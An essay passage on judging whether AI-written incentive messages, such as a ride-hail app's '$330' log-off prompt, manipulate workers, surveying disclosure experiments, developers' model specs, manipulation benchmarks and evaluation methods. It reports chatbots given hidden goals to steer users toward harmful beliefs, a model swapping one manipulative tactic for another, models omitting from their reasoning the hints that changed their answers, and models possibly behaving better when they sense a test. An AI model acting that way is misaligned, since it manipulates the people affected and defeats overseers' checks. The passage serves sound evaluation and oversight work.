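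### When an explained nudge keeps working

The fourth question, whether a design still works after disclosure, is too easy a test to use alone. Defaults, the options that apply unless people change them, passed it in two studies. In *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged*, George Loewenstein and colleagues (2015) had people fill in a hypothetical advance directive, a document setting out the medical care they would want if they became too ill to say. The researchers told people about the default either before they chose or afterward, when they could still revise their choices, and the default still influenced them. Bruns, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and colleagues (2018) found in *Can Nudges Be Transparent and Yet Effective?* that a default raised donations to climate protection even when people knew about its likely influence and its purpose.

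An influence that survives disclosure doesn't depend much on secrecy, but it may still depend on a mistake. It can be harmless, as when people keep a disclosed default because they have no strong preference or take it as sensible advice. But a driver can know that a $330 target is arbitrary and still hate stopping at $320. If an explanation lowered the weight he gives the missing $10 from 4/3 to 1.3, the $10 would count as $13, and he would keep driving.

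An effect that disappears after disclosure is more informative, although the wording of the disclosure matters a lot. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* reports an experiment in which 488 Americans asked a chatbot for advice on a topic they had chosen. The chatbot had secret instructions to push them toward a harmful belief, such as one in favor of risky financial decisions. After its third reply, about half of the participants saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, they also saw labels on replies that used emotional, cognitive or social pressure, and could open a reply to see the exact phrase, how it might be influencing them and what hidden incentive it served.

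People without the labels moved 15.3 points toward the harmful belief on a 100-point scale, while those with the labels moved 3.3 points, 78% less. The researchers assigned the labels at random, so this is good evidence that explaining an influence can greatly weaken it, at least within one session.

It doesn't show that people were thinking more carefully, though. Everyone in the experiment talked to a manipulative chatbot, so we don't know whether the labels would also have made people reject good advice. People who saw the labels also rated the chatbot as less capable, which could be a sign of general distrust. They went along with the chatbot in about 40% of their messages, and accused it of having an agenda or told it to stop manipulating them in fewer than 5%. The paper also cites earlier research in which disclosure backfired, for instance by making people feel more pressure to follow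 advice they distrusted.

A company that wants to pass a disclosure test can choose a wording that is less likely to change people's decisions. "We picked $330 because it's just above what you've made" will probably change fewer decisions than "This message may be manipulating you", though both are disclosures of a sort. A model checking its own draft should therefore try several wordings, and they should cover the purpose of the message as well as where the number came from.

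An incentive can also influence whether people approve of it. An app that has congratulated drivers on every round sum for a year may have taught them to enjoy round sums, which would partly explain their approval. People may also defend a choice because they have already made it. The company can reduce the problem by asking drivers who have never seen the message, or by asking drivers on a day off. It can't eliminate the problem, because outside influences shape everyone's preferences, and it would be odd to dismiss a driver's considered opinion just because an app helped form it.

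The check can also be too strict. A rule against every draft that works mostly through encouragement would also exclude a marathon crowd's cheering, which gives runners no money and almost no information, and a walking app's note that someone is 200 steps from her goal. Cheering is acceptable because the runners chose to race and would mostly welcome it. A sensible rule would be to reject a draft when its effect comes mostly from framing, it serves a goal the person never had, and it requires the person to give up more than something trivial. A cheerful reminder to upload a profile photo needs far less checking than a prompt that keeps someone driving after eleven hours.

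### The rules developers have written

Companies that develop language models address manipulation in the documents they publish about how they want the models to behave. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic tells Claude not to influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or bypassing their rational agency, and to appeal to emotion or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. Anthropic adds that if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong.

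That is close to the disclosure question, but it concerns the model's comfort rather than the driver's approval. The two can differ, since a model that has seen thousands of progress bars and near-target alerts in its training data might not hesitate to disclose another one. The rule against exploiting weaknesses fits the log-off message better, provided the model recognizes the driver's dislike of falling short of a target as a weakness.

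OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version) includes a commitment not to let anyone use its models for "targeted or scaled" manipulation or to undermine human autonomy. A system that sends personal bonuses to a million drivers is both targeted and scaled, so whether it breaks this commitment depends on whether the bonuses count as manipulation. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list two other relevant additions from fall 2025, a section called "No other objectives" and guidance discouraging behavior that could make people emotionally reliant on the assistant. Companies building on the models can't switch off the guidance on emotional reliance.

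OpenAI published a reorganized version of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026, after updates in December 2025 and August 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now need to understand people's intentions and values well enough to handle situations their instructions don't cover. OpenAI organized the new Spec around five values, including human agency and honesty. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), supporting human agency means making people better able to understand, choose and act for themselves. Honesty and transparency include being truthful about what the model does and how certain it is.

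The agency standard is the most useful part for incentive design because it focuses on what an influence adds. A forecast of next hour's earnings helps a driver choose in a way that an arbitrary figure like $330 doesn't. But the Spec may give little help with borderline designs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, and complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. The log-off message is a hard case because it is true and mild, and a paying customer might well ask for it.

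The model's input may not show that there is a driver. In the 2025 version, OpenAI pointed out that a model working inside another company's software can't detect whether a separate end user exists, or what that person will see. That version also gave application developers' instructions priority over users'. A ride-hail company that wants its model to take drivers' interests into account therefore has to give the model information on who the drivers are, what they will see and how long they have been working.

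### Predicting how far people will move

The questions about framing, mistakes and harm require the model to predict how people will respond. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) tested how well models can do this. They had 1,035 people in the United States and Britain choose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and rate their agreement with a related statement from 0 to 100. Each person then discussed the question with GPT-4o. Depending on the group, the model had a harmful hidden goal, a beneficial one or none, and either did or didn't use the person's profile. Afterward, everyone rated the statement again.

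The researchers gave four models the finished conversations and the first ratings, and asked them to predict the second ratings. The correlation between predicted and actual change ranged from 0.38 to 0.46, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The models could therefore predict, to some extent, whose ratings had changed and in which direction.

The models were much worse at predicting how far people's ratings would move. Ratings moved up or down by about 16 points on average, so predicting no change for anyone would have given an average error of about 16. GPT-4o, the best of the four, was off by 14.3 points on average. The other three were off by 15.6 to 16.6, about the same as predicting no change. GPT-4o tended to underestimate the change, which is the more worrying error in a safety check, while Llama 3.1 overestimated it.

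Adding people's demographic details and personality scores didn't consistently improve the predictions. If a model can't tell from these profiles who is susceptible, it can't use them to protect the people who would be hurt most.

Shen and colleagues also ran the conversations through several existing tests for manipulative language, and the results had almost no relationship with how far people's beliefs moved. Akbulut and colleagues had found much the same when they counted manipulative tactics. The tests are still useful, because a guilt trip is manipulative even if it fails. But a model should estimate separately whether a design uses a manipulative method and how strongly it will affect people.

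Checking a draft bonus is harder than the study's task in one respect, because the models in the study could read people's replies, and nobody has replied to a draft yet. On the other hand, a ride-hail company would have years of records of how its drivers respond to offers, and the best models now available are well ahead of the four in the study. But nobody has shown that a newer model can predict how many more minutes a particular driver will work because of a sentence on a screen.

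### Whether model judges agree with people

A model that can't predict the effect well may still be able to recognize a manipulative design. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for this kind of judgment, built from 1,000 invented situations involving emotional support, shopping, life planning, civic issues and rules with unclear boundaries. Each of 13 models held a four-turn conversation in every situation, with GPT-4o playing the user. GPT-4o also scored each conversation from 0 to 10 on 15 strategies, such as false urgency, invented authority and encouraging dependence.

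Four models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2, averaged more than 30 points out of 150. GPT-5.4 scored lower despite being about as capable, so more capable models are not necessarily more manipulative. The scores don't measure ordinary behavior, because the researchers gave each model a hidden goal and a description of the user's weaknesses, and told the judge to find as many strategies as it could and not to give zeros lightly.

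To check the judge, 14 people scored 1,680 of the conversations, with two people reading each. They used the scale very differently, and some gave totals anywhere from 0 to 120. After the researchers adjusted for each person's scoring habits, the correlation between the human scores and the judge's was 0.459. Yue and colleagues call this strong evidence that the judge is reliable, which seems generous, because the judge's scores account for only about a fifth of the variation in the human ones (0.459² ≈ 0.21). That may be enough to compare models over a thousand conversations, but it isn't enough to decide whether one particular message should go out.

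The benchmark's most impressive figure, a correlation of −0.89 showing that users' resistance to influence fell as manipulation scores rose, is also weaker than it looks. The same judge assigned both scores, and the simulated users, unlike real drivers, had instructions to waver 30% to 60% of the time when the assistant hit one of their weaknesses.

In a follow-up test of two of the models, the researchers told DeepSeek-V3.2 to put complete information and the user's autonomy first. Its average scores for encouraging dependence and for emotional blackmail each fell by more than a point, but its scores for blurring concepts and for hiding its aims behind a neutral manner went up. The researchers think this may just be more cautious phrasing. The model may also have replaced one tactic with another. Something similar happened when Williams and colleagues stopped a model from lying about bookings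 and it began talking people out of their trips. GPT-5.4's simulated users resisted about equally well whatever instructions the model was given.

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* reports worse results with a model judge. Two of the researchers labeled the tactics in 100 chatbot replies, and then a language model did the same. The researchers measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.35 to 0.49 between the two people, which is moderate, but only 0.01 to 0.11 between the model and the people.

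The researchers got around this problem by having the chatbot choose its tactic before writing each reply, then taking the labels from this plan. None of the 12 people who tried an early version rejected a label outright. A model that designs an incentive could keep a similar record of why it chose each element, which might reveal more than the finished screen. But the method worked here because the researchers had told the chatbot to plan its manipulation. A model that had picked up a habit of manipulative design from its training might have no plan to record.

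### Marking its own work

A model's check of an incentive design is less reliable when the model also wrote the design. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that GPT-4 and Llama 2 gave their own summaries higher scores than other summaries that people considered equally good. The better a model was at recognizing its own summaries, the more it favored them. The study tested old models on summaries rather than bonus plans, but a ride-hail company would be unwise to assume that a newer model judging its own bonus plan is free of this bias.

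*SpecEval* (2025) uses this kind of self-judgment to test whether a company's models follow the company's own written rules, with a model from the same company as the judge. Among 16 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 84% against an earlier version of Anthropic's constitution, and GPT-4.1 averaged 79% against OpenAI's Model Spec, with lower scores on some important rules, including the one on avoiding political manipulation. A company can't easily dismiss a low score from its own judge, but a high score is weaker evidence because the model that wrote the answers and the model that judged them may have the same blind spots.

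Asking the model why it made a choice has a similar problem. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers put hints about the answers into test questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 about 39%. A model could likewise write that it chose $330 because drivers like to know their progress, when it actually chose that figure because similar figures keep people working.

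The company can get around this by changing the facts it gives the model and checking whether the design changes. It could give the model the same assignment twice, once with a note that round-sum targets mean nothing to most drivers but still keep them online, and once with a note that drivers find them useful but don't drive any longer because of them. A model that keeps the $330 in the first case and drops it in the second is choosing the figure for its effect on hours, whatever reasons it gives. This comes close to Klenk's test of whether an influencer cares about revealing reasons. The experiment is almost impossible to run on a human designer, who would remember the first assignment, but a company can run it on a model a thousand times, starting fresh each time. The model may behave better than usual, though, if the assignment looks like a test.

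### What to check outside the model

A randomized trial can measure effects that the model can only predict, but it needs to be fairly large. If the length of drivers' shifts typically varies by two hours either way, a company needs about 4,600 drivers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 7-minute difference. Detecting the same difference among the most tired tenth of drivers would take ten times as many. A big platform has enough drivers for this, but an outside researcher usually doesn't, which is a good reason to require platforms to share the results.

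The trial can also estimate the message's value in dollars. Suppose the company offers some drivers who are logging off a plain bonus of $1, $2, $3 or $4 for earning another $10, and shows others only the $330 message. If the message keeps as many drivers on the road as the $3 bonus does, the company is getting about $3 worth of persuasion from each of them without paying for it. This comparison doesn't require anyone to settle what manipulation is. It will be less reliable if many drivers mistake $330 for a bonus threshold, but the company can also ask them whether they did.

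The company has to ask drivers whether they were glad they stayed, because neither comparison shows this. It should ask preferably the next day, after they have slept. It should also ask drivers who never saw the message, because people regret late nights for many reasons. If 30% of drivers who saw it regret their last hour and 22% of the others do, the message probably accounts for the extra 8 points. Explaining why the app showed $330 and then asking again would measure informed endorsement more directly. The drivers who suffered most may have quit or may ignore the survey, so the company should also look at who didn't answer.

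A separate reviewer helps because the model and the team that commissioned the message both have reasons to approve it. A model from another developer wouldn't be judging its own writing, though it may have learned the same habits from much the same text. People can better judge whether the message would bother them, and some of the reviewers should be drivers. Given how differently people scored the CogManip conversations, one reviewer isn't enough, and disagreements are worth recording instead of averaging away.

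Reviewers can't read every personalized message, and a random sample may look mostly fine. They would do better to start with the messages that had the largest measured effect on hours worked, and with the drivers who received them after the longest shifts. They also need to see the objective, the rejected drafts and the trial results, because they can't tell from the screen alone whose target $330 was.
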